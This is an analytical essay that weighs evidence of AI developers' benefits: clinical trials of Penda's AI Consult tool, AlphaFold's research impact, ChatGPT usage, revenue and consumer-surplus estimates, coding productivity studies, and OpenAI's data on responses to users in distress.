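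*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 of the clinics. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. After some resigned, 57 had access and 49 did not. Splitting clinicians within each clinic matters because clinics in some parts of Nairobi may see sicker patients than clinics in others.

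A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool, or that the study was about AI. They scored each visit from 1 to 5 on four aspects of care, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The main results cover March 1 to April 18, 2025.

| Type of error | Visits with an error, without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction | 95% interval |
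| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% | 22% to 41% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% | 1% to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% | 7% to 24% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% | 7% to 18% |

The error rates in the table are calculated from the number of visits needed to avert one error. For diagnosis, that number was 18.1, which is 5.5 errors averted per 100 visits. Because this was a 16% reduction, the comparison group's rate was about 35 errors per 100 visits.

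This is good evidence by industry standards. Real clinicians treated real patients, access to the tool was randomised, and the graders had no reason to favour either group. However, OpenAI paid for the study, chose the graders and helped analyse the results. The graders also often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of physicians scored only 0.23 on whether a diagnosis was wrong and 0.22 on treatment. But careless grading would affect both groups equally and would tend to hide a real difference rather than create one.

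A more serious worry is that the graders saw only the notes. AI Consult pushes clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. If a clinician asks about a fever but doesn't write down the answer, a grader may record an error. If the tool prompts the clinician to write it down, that error disappears, but the patient's care is the same. History-taking, which depends most on what the clinician writes, improved the most. Longer notes are a less convincing explanation for the fall in wrong prescriptions that the graders also found.

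Korom and colleagues repeated the grading with AI models. GPT-4.1's grades showed a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 12.7% in the physicians' grades. One explanation they raise is that clinicians who get feedback from a model learn to write notes that models grade well.

### Why fewer errors is an intermediate result

Fewer errors are an intermediate outcome, meaning a change that should lead to the final outcome, better health. Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. If the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear about 23% of the time. Only about 38% of patients answered, and the study was too small to detect a difference of this size.

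The table helps explain why the effect on patients is hard to see. Graders found a treatment error in 57% of visits without the tool, yet more than 95% of the patients who answered the phone felt better within about a week. Most coughs and fevers go away whatever the clinician prescribes. Some errors may still cause harm that a phone call can't detect, such as when an unnecessary antibiotic encourages resistant bacteria.

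Patients' reports are also an imperfect measure. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicines they had wanted.

One patient in each group died after the tool had produced red warnings. In the group without access, the clinician treating a young adult with chest pain could not see the warnings. In the group with access, the warnings recommended oxygen for an infant, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the display was still unreliable in the first weeks. These cases are a reason to think the tool could save lives, but two deaths are far too few to measure whether it does.

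### The trial that counted patients

A second team, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), tested the effect on patients directly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Their main outcome, chosen in advance, was treatment failure within 14 days, defined as a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to more advanced care, or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

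Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the team estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no statistically significant benefit.

The raw count slightly favours the clinicians without the tool, while the adjusted estimate favours those with it, probably because the two groups worked in different places. At the Pipeline clinic, 585 patients saw a clinician without the tool and 90 saw one with it, while at Kawangware the numbers were 24 and 329. If clinicians with the tool worked where treatments fail more often, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The adjustment corrects for this, and the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics. This is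 encouraging, but a benefit that appears only after adjustment, and could still be due to chance, is weak evidence that a developer is meeting its mission.

The trial rules out a large benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, and their interval excludes a halving. The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more.

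The trial could easily miss a smaller benefit. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors did in the first study, the rate would go from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that drop would take about 128,000 patients, under the trial's own assumptions about chance and about similarities between patients of the same clinician. Hospital admissions and deaths numbered 14 with the tool and 17 without. The team's advisers estimated that detecting a difference in these would also take more than 100,000 patients, and the team decided not to extend the trial.

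The tool did improve documented treatment plans, raising the odds of an appropriate one by 71% in 2,000 visits that the experts reviewed. But the trial found no difference in whether feverish patients got the right antibiotics, or in how clinicians handled high blood pressure and malnutrition. The University of Birmingham, one of the institutions involved, reported the better decisions in the headline of its press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, and the lack of a significant effect on patients in the line below.

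Good advice may not improve health, partly because clinicians don't always follow it. Experts rated 92% of 1,000 red warnings as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians ignored the advice in 23% of these cases. In the first study, the tool had little effect on treatment errors for a month (a 4% reduction, which could easily be due to chance), until Penda began coaching clinicians and showing them how they ranked against colleagues. The trial added no such incentives, so its results are closer to what an ordinary clinic could expect from installing the software.

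The system may still be worth installing, since the model cost about 4 cents per patient and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

The Gates Foundation paid for the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda and also led the first study. The team had publicly registered the trial, which makes a disappointing result much harder to hide.

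Clinicians are enthusiastic. A clinical officer named Njeri told Michigan Public (2026) that she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, with the tool's help, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said. We can't tell from her account how often this happens. But the trial might not have counted the benefit to this child, since a missed heart defect can take much longer than 14 days to cause visible problems.

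### Microsoft's 83% on simulated patients

Tests without patients have produced much larger numbers. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents as if they were a panel of doctors. It works through a simulated case by asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%.

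These results show that the system can find a diagnosis when the relevant facts are available and a correct answer exists, which is a real achievement. But EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish patient outcomes. At Penda, hurried clinicians ignored some warnings, and some illnesses would have cleared up anyway. These factors affected whether good advice improved health, and a simulation includes none of them.

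The size of Microsoft's lead also depends on which doctors it picked for comparison and what they were allowed to consult. In a 2025 version of the test, MAI-DxO scored 85% and a panel of 21 doctors scored 19.9%, but Microsoft had barred the doctors from consulting textbooks, search engines or colleagues, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. In the new study, doctors scored 22% without references and 36% with them, as the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. The system scored nearly four times as high as doctors without references, 2.3 times as high as doctors with them, and 1.7 times as high on the emergency cases. Microsoft did not test specialists or teams, who would handle the hardest cases in a real hospital.

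It is also unclear which company deserves the credit. Much of the system's improvement came from the underlying models, and it did best with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, according to the Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (凤凰网, 2026). Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The study could provide the missing evidence if it measures what happens to the patients as well as whether the diagnoses were right.

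Outcome studies are slow. GPT-4o was no longer OpenAI's best model for health by the time the first Penda study came out, and the trial appeared almost a year later. A newer model might help patients more, but showing this would require a separate trial, and the Penda results are a reason not to assume it from a higher test score.

### What AlphaFold added to research

A protein is a chain of small molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a complicated shape. The shape determines what the protein does in the body and where a drug could attach to it. Working out one shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence, which is cheap to obtain. Google DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predictions in July 2021, and a year later its free database covered more than 200 million proteins.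 Two of AlphaFold 2's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

The AlphaFold database is an output. Google DeepMind (2025) also reports that more than 35,000 papers have cited AlphaFold and more than 200,000 have used elements of it in their methods. These counts measure use. They show that biologists find the tool valuable, but some of them would have made the same discoveries with another method.

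Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, tried to estimate what AlphaFold added. They work at the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy. They matched researchers who built on AlphaFold with others who had similar publication records, fields, locations and involvement in Covid-19 research. They then compared how much each group's work changed, a method called difference-in-differences:

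effect = (users after − users before) − (non-users after − non-users before)

For example, if users went from 10 structures a year to 16 while similar non-users went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be 5 structures a year. Subtracting the change among non-users removes the effect of anything that influenced the whole field, such as better microscopes.

The evaluation found that AlphaFold users submitted 45% to 49% more experimental protein structures than the baseline. They published only slightly more papers, with gains of 2.5% for individual researchers and 5.1% for laboratories. Patents were 22.6% more likely to cite the researchers' work, by the report's estimate. Google DeepMind highlights the finding that papers linked to AlphaFold were about twice as likely to be cited in a clinical article. However, there was no significant difference for individual researchers or laboratories,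 and clinical citations don't measure whether patients benefited.

Google DeepMind supported the evaluation, and the Innovation Growth Lab says it kept full control of the method and report. I would worry less about the funding than about how laboratories that adopt a new tool differ from those that don't. Matching laboratories on their recorded characteristics cannot account for differences in ambition. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that AlphaFold users may be more innovative or better resourced, in which case some of the 45% would have happened anyway.

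### Comparing proteins instead of scientists

The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoid much of this problem by comparing proteins. AlphaFold's predictions added little for proteins that already had an experimental structure, but gave new information about the rest. If AlphaFold helps research, work on proteins without an experimental structure should speed up relative to work on the others after July 2021, regardless of which scientists choose to use it.

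In a curated set of about 547,000 proteins, research on those with previously unsolved structures rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others after AlphaFold's release, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. The two groups had followed similar trends before the release. Papers on the previously unsolved proteins also cited AlphaFold about 50% more often, which makes it less likely that something else caused the increase.

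One of the papers in their data came from the biochemist Andrea Pauli, who studies how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted that a group of three sperm proteins was involved, including one with no known role in reproduction, and further experiments confirmed this. A citation count cannot distinguish a discovery that AlphaFold contributed to from a passing mention of it.

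A relative increase can still overstate the gain to science as a whole. Suppose each group of proteins had 100 papers a year, and AlphaFold led scientists to write 10 of those papers about unsolved proteins instead of solved ones. The counts would be 90 and 110, a relative increase of 22%, but the total would remain 200. The shift could still be valuable, because scientists had neglected the unsolved proteins.

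Hill and Stein also found that the total number of experimental structures hardly changed after AlphaFold. This can be consistent with a 45% increase among users. If users had been producing a tenth of all structures, a 45% increase would raise the total by only 4.5%, which would be difficult to see. The 45% figure is therefore not evidence of a similar increase across the field. Scientists' methods clearly did change. They increasingly use a predicted structure as the starting point for interpreting their experiments, and by early 2024 more than half of the structures without a close known relative that reported such a starting point had taken it from AlphaFold.

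Hill and Stein did not find this effect in an early step of drug discovery, which is to test whether small molecules attach to a protein. These tests did not increase for the newly predicted proteins, though the estimate is imprecise and leaves out work that drug companies keep private. Their preferred explanation is that before a company invests in a drug, it needs to know not only the protein's shape but also what the protein does and whether it plays a part in a disease. Many of these proteins are still poorly understood. Research linking them to disease has started to increase, so the drugs may come later.

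Drugs usually take 10 to 15 years to develop, so it would be unfair to count the lack of new treatments as a failure. Even saquinavir, the first HIV drug of its type, was approved six years after scientists published the structure of its target, and regulators were hurrying because of the AIDS epidemic. The evidence so far supports the claim that AlphaFold has helped basic research, but not yet the claim that it has cured anyone.

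### Whether a showcase says anything about the company

Google DeepMind chose an unusually suitable problem in protein folding. The Innovation Growth Lab describes it as a bottleneck for a whole field, with a huge number of possible answers and good data to learn from. Outsiders also ran a regular competition that scored predictions against unpublished structures. A general chatbot has none of these advantages, so AlphaFold's record is weak evidence that Gemini benefits its users.

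OpenAI and Penda chose each other, and Penda is not a typical clinic. It had kept electronic records since 2017 and had already used simpler software to raise compliance with national guidelines from 40% to over 90%. This experience made the AI tool easier to introduce, but the earlier gains may have left less to improve. A clinic with worse care might gain more from the same tool, or might never get it working.

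The cases also differ in how much of the benefit depended on the developer. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could replace GPT-4o with another model. If a rival's model would have done nearly as well, most of the benefit is due to the tool and Penda's staff, and OpenAI's impact is small. The evidence that the developer made a difference is stronger for AlphaFold. The best entries in the prediction competition had rarely scored above 40 out of 100 through 2016, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020, which surprised experts. Another team would presumably have reached that accuracy eventually, so Google DeepMind's impact is the unknown number of years of research it saved.

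Developers can mislead by choosing which projects to disclose, as well as which trials. Suppose a developer backs 20 health projects that on average do nothing. Some help and some harm, and their true effects follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 5%. The best of the 20 would typically improve health by about 9%. That benefit would be real, but the developer's health work as a whole would have achieved nothing. The same caution applies to charitable grants for health, such as those from the OpenAI Foundation.

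A developer could deal with this by publishing a full list of its health or science projects, letting an outsider pick several at random for evaluation, and committing to publish every result. Because the selection would be random, the results could be used to estimate the benefit of the whole list, including projects the developer would not have publicized. The estimate would not cover the developer's main products, which most people use without a clinician to check the advice or a researcher to call them two weeks later.

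## What ChatGPT's billion users and rising revenue show about benefit

The Nairobi studies tested one tool in a single chain of clinics. Most people use ChatGPT on their own, for whatever they like, and OpenAI's evidence that this wider use benefits people is mostly growth. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026. The company had announced its first billion in July. CTV News reported that those totals cover all OpenAI's products, including the programming tool Codex. The 900 million OpenAI gave in March was for ChatGPT alone, so growth since then is probably a little smaller than it looks.

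### Why use counts for something

People choose to use ChatGPT and can stop at any time. In March, a little over 50 million of its 900 million weekly users (about 6%) had a subscription. A free product that helped nobody would lose most of its users within weeks. Users also know things about their own lives that no evaluator does. If a man keeps going back to ChatGPT for help with letters from his landlord, it probably makes the letters easier to deal with.

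Falling prices strengthen the case because they let more people afford the technology. App makers pay OpenAI by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In July OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a low-cost model, by 80%, to $0.20 per million tokens of input and $1.20 per million of output, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* (2026). Processing a long novel costs about 4 cents at the new input price.

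When OpenAI (2026) announced $122 billion of new investment in March, it wrote, "This is commercial scale, and it is mission scale." It argues that giving people useful AI early is the fastest way to spread AI's benefits. Its chief financial officer, Friar (2026), adds in *The Work Now Within Reach* that free access, supported by advertising, lets people discover where AI helps them. She reports that six months after signing up, people on individual plans send about 50% more messages a day than in their first month and have tried about twice as many kinds of task.

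Averages like these can rise because light users quit. If one person sends two messages a day and another sends ten, the average is six. When the first person quits, it becomes ten, although nobody is using ChatGPT more. Friar's figure supports her argument only if it follows the same people throughout, including those who left.

Use on this scale is good evidence that ChatGPT has some use, but weaker evidence that it makes people better off, since people also keep returning to things that harm them, such as cigarettes and slot machines. The growth from 900 million to 1.2 billion users adds little evidence, because a popular product was likely to keep growing whether or not it benefited people.

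### What revenue adds

OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up almost 50% from the second, as The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported. That was almost three times its revenue a year earlier. Payment is a stronger sign of benefit than free use, because customers give up money for the product.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI also had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion that quarter. It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Much of that spending presumably went to research and future products, but investors are still paying for part of what users enjoy, and they may not always do so.

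The revenue figures are also less reliable than they seem. On September 29, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion, but OpenAI later told investors that it had ended September at roughly $50 billion a year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, explains that companies typically calculate such a figure by extrapolating a year's revenue from a quarter, a month or even a day. OpenAI declined to tell her how it calculates its own. Developers' figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic reported $16.96 billion for the same quarter, but it includes sales made through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales. If a customer paid $100 through a partner that kept $20, the first method would record $100 and the second $80.

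Revenue and benefit can move in opposite directions, even when the revenue figure is perfectly accurate. After an 80% cut in a model's price, customers must use it five times as much for revenue to stay level. If they use it only three times as much, they are clearly better off, but revenue from that model falls by 40%.

By the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue was still about $50 billion, roughly 20% below its internal expectations. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had said in an interview that OpenAI would put its mission first if it ever conflicted with returns, and that the company was ready to grow revenue more slowly than it could (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). The shortfall is weak evidence of such restraint. A company that deliberately held back would have planned for slower growth, but OpenAI missed its own targets, partly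 because customers disliked its latest model.

Valuation is an even less direct measure of benefit than revenue. Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, and it has since lowered the valuation it is seeking in a new funding round. A valuation is an estimate of future profits, which can fall because a rival has released a better or cheaper product, even though users would benefit from that product.

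### From one user to $183 billion a year

Consumer surplus is a better measure of benefit than revenue. Economists define it as the difference between the most someone would pay for a product and what they do pay. A woman who would pay $30 a month for a chatbot and pays $20 gets $10 of surplus. A man who would pay $8 and uses the free version gets $8, although he adds nothing to the developer's subscription revenue.

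*What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026) estimated this surplus for the United States. Because people already had the tools, the researchers asked how much they would have to be paid to give up the tools. In March 2026 they surveyed adults who use AI and kept 1,908 usable answers. Each person saw one randomly chosen offer, between $1 and $500, for going without all AI tools for a month, and answered yes or no.

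One yes or no reveals little about one person, but together the answers trace a curve. Let S(p) be the share of users who would refuse p dollars and keep their AI tools. The average value per user is the area under that curve up to the largest offer:

average value = ∫₀⁵⁰⁰ S(p) dp

This came to $124.50 a month, or $1,494 a year. The team multiplied it by the estimated number of American users aged 18 to 64:

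$124.50 × 12 × 115.33 million = $172 billion a year

The most recent estimate is $183 billion, from a survey of 2,000 people in July 2026. *What is generative AI worth?*, Nguyen's web page tracking the results, puts the July 2025 figure at $116 billion. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, so the latest rise came from additional users. At March's value per user, a total of $183 billion would require about 122 million users.

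These totals are far larger than the companies' revenue. In an article excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion of US revenue from generative AI at four large developers. If the estimate is even roughly right, revenue greatly understates the benefit, which helps OpenAI's case.

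However, the average comes from a very uneven distribution. The median user in March would have given up AI for a month for $11.48, about a tenth of the average. About 12% would have refused even $500. If each of them counts as $500, they contribute $60 of the $124.50 average, so about an eighth of users account for almost half the national total. The figure also depends on when researchers ask. In a smaller survey in December 2024, half of users would have given up their chatbots for 52 cents.

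Nobody in the March survey had to go without AI, and people may overstate what they would demand when the offer is hypothetical. Other choices push the estimate down, since the $500 cap excludes any value above it and losing AI for a year may be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month. The surplus is probably large, but "$183 billion" is much more precise than the method can support.

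### When users would pay for everyone to leave

A deeper problem is that the question concerns one person leaving while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues showed how much this can matter in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), which reports real-money experiments with more than 1,000 American college students.

The researchers first asked how much students would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while others kept theirs. TikTok users wanted $59 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual measure, both products create a large surplus. The researchers then asked about a deactivation that included the other students at their university. On average, TikTok users would *pay* $28 for this and Instagram users $10.

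The two answers are consistent. A student who leaves alone misses what everyone else is talking about, and the $59 partly reflects that exclusion, which would be smaller if everyone left. The product creates part of the harm that people use it to avoid, and the usual measure counts avoiding that harm as a benefit.

Much of ChatGPT's surplus is probably real because, unlike a social network, it can be useful even if nobody else uses it. A recipe, for example, is just as useful if nobody else has one. But some uses are competitive. Suppose that 100 people apply for 10 jobs and each pays $20 for an AI tool to polish their application. No applicant would give up the tool while the other 99 kept it. But there are still only 10 jobs, so if employers learn nothing from the polish, the applicants as a group are $2,000 worse off, even though a survey would record a positive surplus for each of them.

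One person's use of AI can also help others, as when a nurse's use benefits a patient. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could adapt the students' question and ask people how much they would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone in their school or profession to lose access for a month. Until someone does this, it is hard to say how much of the $183 billion reflects this kind of competition.

Dependence raises the same difficulty. Regular users in the March survey had median valuations about $37 a month higher than infrequent ones. They may use AI more because it helps them more, but someone who has stopped practising a skill also needs more money to give up the tool that replaced it. If a translator's German gets worse after two years of using ChatGPT, her measured surplus rises. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that their estimate leaves out addiction and loss of expertise.

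A sum of users' valuations also leaves out people who never chose the product. If a scammer uses a chatbot to take a pensioner's savings, the sum excludes her loss but could include the value the scammer places on the chatbot. And a user in crisis may place the most value on the conversations that are harming them.

The benefits also do not reach everyone equally. Men valued the tools at about $9 a month more than women did, after adjusting for other characteristics, though a college degree made no significant difference. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) covers more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects between 2019 and 2024. It attributes a 3.6% rise in programmers' output to AI and finds that nearly all the gains went to experienced programmers. OpenAI's mission is to benefit *all* of humanity, but a national total does not show how many people gained.

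### More code, few more downloads

Programming is a good test of whether people who do more with AI also achieve more, because software projects record every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with developers who were similarly active in the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

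The tools came in three generations. The first completed code as the developer typed, the second worked alongside the developer, and the third carried out whole tasks alone. Developers who had adopted all three changed as follows:

| Measure | What it counts | Level compared with no AI tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | Text written | 17.3 times |
| Commits | Saved bundles of related changes | 2.8 times |
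| Pull requests | Changes submitted for others to review | 2.5 times |
| Projects | Separate collections of code worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | Versions packaged for users | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%, so an evaluator who measured the amount of code written would find a much larger improvement than one who counted releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinkage by the human work between the steps. Someone still has to decide what to build, review it and prepare it for release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with two inputs, code C and human work H, shows what this implies. If the two have equal weight and both start at 1, output is:

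(½ × C⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

In this model, doubling the code while human work stays the same raises output by 21%, and no amount of extra code raises it by more than 26%. Further gains would require AI to take over review and planning, or people to do more of both.

The researchers then checked whether people used the additional software, measuring use by ratings or downloads on the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge. The number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four platforms. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data are not enough to tell which. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, which could account for much of the benefit.

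*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies one such company. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year, and by April 2026 the company had almost reached the target. The study compared the output of 802 developers before and after each adopted AI. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. Longer working time explains at most a fifth of the gain, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting up their work.

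The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, which is encouraging because a large increase in bad code should have raised it. But each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, and human reviewers increasingly approved them without comment. Some faults also take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues note that a measure becomes less reliable once it is a target, and they call throughput "only a proxy for productivity". They chose a firm with unlimited AI tools and keen management, so other firms should probably expect smaller gains.

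Doubling the number of pull requests is an output in this field's terms. Neither the pull requests nor the reversals show whether the firm's customers got better software. OpenAI's own reports have the same gap. Friar writes that OpenAI's research organisation uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures the agents' effort, which can produce a discovery or nothing.

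### What conversation logs leave out

Developers also hold a large body of evidence in users' conversations. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked at OpenAI, used AI models to classify messages from more than a million conversations without any person reading them. By mid-2025, more than 70% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Practical guidance, information and writing made up nearly 80% of conversations. Programming accounted for only about 4% of messages, so the software studies provide little evidence about the typical ChatGPT user.

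People used Claude differently. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic analysed about four million conversations and found that software development and writing made up nearly half. Neither dataset runs past mid-2025, and the agents of 2026 have surely changed the mix of tasks.

Logs like these are excellent evidence of what people ask for. They can show that a developer advertises cures for disease when most of its customers want help with emails, though that help has some value too. They are poor evidence of benefit because they stop when the conversation does. Chatterji and colleagues also classified users' reactions and found that satisfied ones greatly outnumbered dissatisfied ones. But someone may say thank you for a confident, wrong answer about tax and find out a year later, and a pupil may be delighted with a finished essay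 without learning anything.

Anthropic tried to go further in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025). It had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken without AI, and concluded that Claude cut the time by about 80%. This estimate omits time that users spend on the task after the conversation. If a 90-minute task takes 18 minutes with AI and the user then spends an hour checking and correcting the result, the saving is 12 minutes, or 13%. The estimate also assumes that people would have done the tasks anyway, though many would have skipped them.

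Penda's graders could not see what happened to patients afterwards either, but the second team there followed the patients. A chatbot developer could likewise follow its users by giving a random half of consenting volunteers a free subscription, then comparing the two halves' exam results, earnings or health a year later. That would measure what the paid version adds to the free one. To measure the effect of having any chatbot, researchers would have to pay some people to stop using chatbots, as the social media researchers did with social media.

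### How much of the benefit belongs to OpenAI

Even if better studies confirm the whole $183 billion, that would be the benefit of all generative AI, and OpenAI is one of several companies that supply it. The survey asked about giving up every AI tool at once, but someone who lost only ChatGPT could quickly switch to Gemini or Claude.

Other chatbots seem to be close substitutes for ChatGPT. In the March survey, 81% of users had used ChatGPT, 55% Gemini and 19% Claude, and the average person used 2.6 products. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how highly users of the three valued their tools. Business customers also switch. Forlini reports that Google's latest model is taking market share, and that one early tester of GPT-6.2 recommended an Anthropic model for coding instead.

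About 94 million of the 115 million Americans in the March estimate would be ChatGPT users. At $124.50 each a month, their surplus from AI is $140 billion a year. But if losing ChatGPT alone would cost each of them $10 a month, because the next-best chatbot is slightly worse or less familiar, ChatGPT's own contribution is $11 billion a year. The $10 is an invented figure, and the real one might be higher or lower. A survey could measure it by asking people to give up ChatGPT but keep other chatbots.

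Dividing the total benefit by market share would not solve the problem. If two identical chatbots each had half the users and one vanished, its users would move to the other and lose nothing. Each developer's impact, taken alone, is therefore zero, even though users would lose the entire benefit if both chatbots vanished. The benefit comes from having at least one of them, so assigning any of it to a particular company requires a further convention about sharing credit.

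Competition also makes it harder to assign credit for low prices. OpenAI cut its prices while customers were turning to cheaper models, including open ones from China, which anyone can download. Its rivals therefore deserve some credit for Luna's low price. OpenAI likewise deserves some credit for the prices its rivals charge, but a survey of its own users would not measure that part of its impact.

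The best argument that OpenAI contributed a lot is that it started the market the others joined when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If everything would have happened exactly one year later without OpenAI, the American surplus in July 2026 would have been $116 billion a year, its July 2025 level. OpenAI's contribution would then be the difference, $67 billion a year. With a three-month delay, it would be far smaller. Nobody can observe how long the delay would have been, and anyone who thinks safety research needed that extra year would count the earlier start against OpenAI.

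## ChatGPT and users in distress

In October 2025, two months after the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's suicide, the company published evidence on how ChatGPT responds to users in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that an October 3 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut unsatisfactory replies by 65% to 80% when users showed signs of psychosis or mania, suicidal thinking, or emotional reliance on the chatbot. OpenAI counted a reply as unsatisfactory if it did not fully comply with guides that the company wrote and outside clinicians reviewed.

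OpenAI also estimated how many users show such signs in a given week. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental distress* (2025) reports that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, and is the source for the numbers of people in the table.

| Signs of | Share of weekly users | People per week | Fewer bad replies in real use | Fewer bad replies, graded by clinicians | Automated test score, August to October |
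| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

One person can show several of these signs, so the rows overlap.

### How much the replies improved

Clinicians found a smaller improvement than OpenAI's automated methods did, but they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other columns show its improvement over the August version of GPT-5.

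According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its automated tests around conversations that its existing models handled poorly, and used AI models to grade the results. Hard tests are sensible, because a test that every model passes cannot detect progress. But a test built from older models' failures exaggerates a new model's improvement. For example, suppose two equally good models each mishandle a different 10% of difficult conversations. If the test includes only the conversations the first model mishandled, the first model scores 0% and the second 100%.

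Two self-harm tests in the addendum already existed when the August model came out, so this problem should affect them less. Failures on them fell from 12.6% to 6.7% and from 19.5% to 11%, reductions of 47% and 44%. On the new tests for psychosis and emotional reliance, failures fell by 90% and 95%. The reductions on the older tests are close to the clinicians' results, so the update probably reduced ChatGPT's failures by closer to half than to nine-tenths.

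The clinicians did not always agree on what a good reply was. They reviewed more than 1,800 replies and reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which a standard score called kappa removes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

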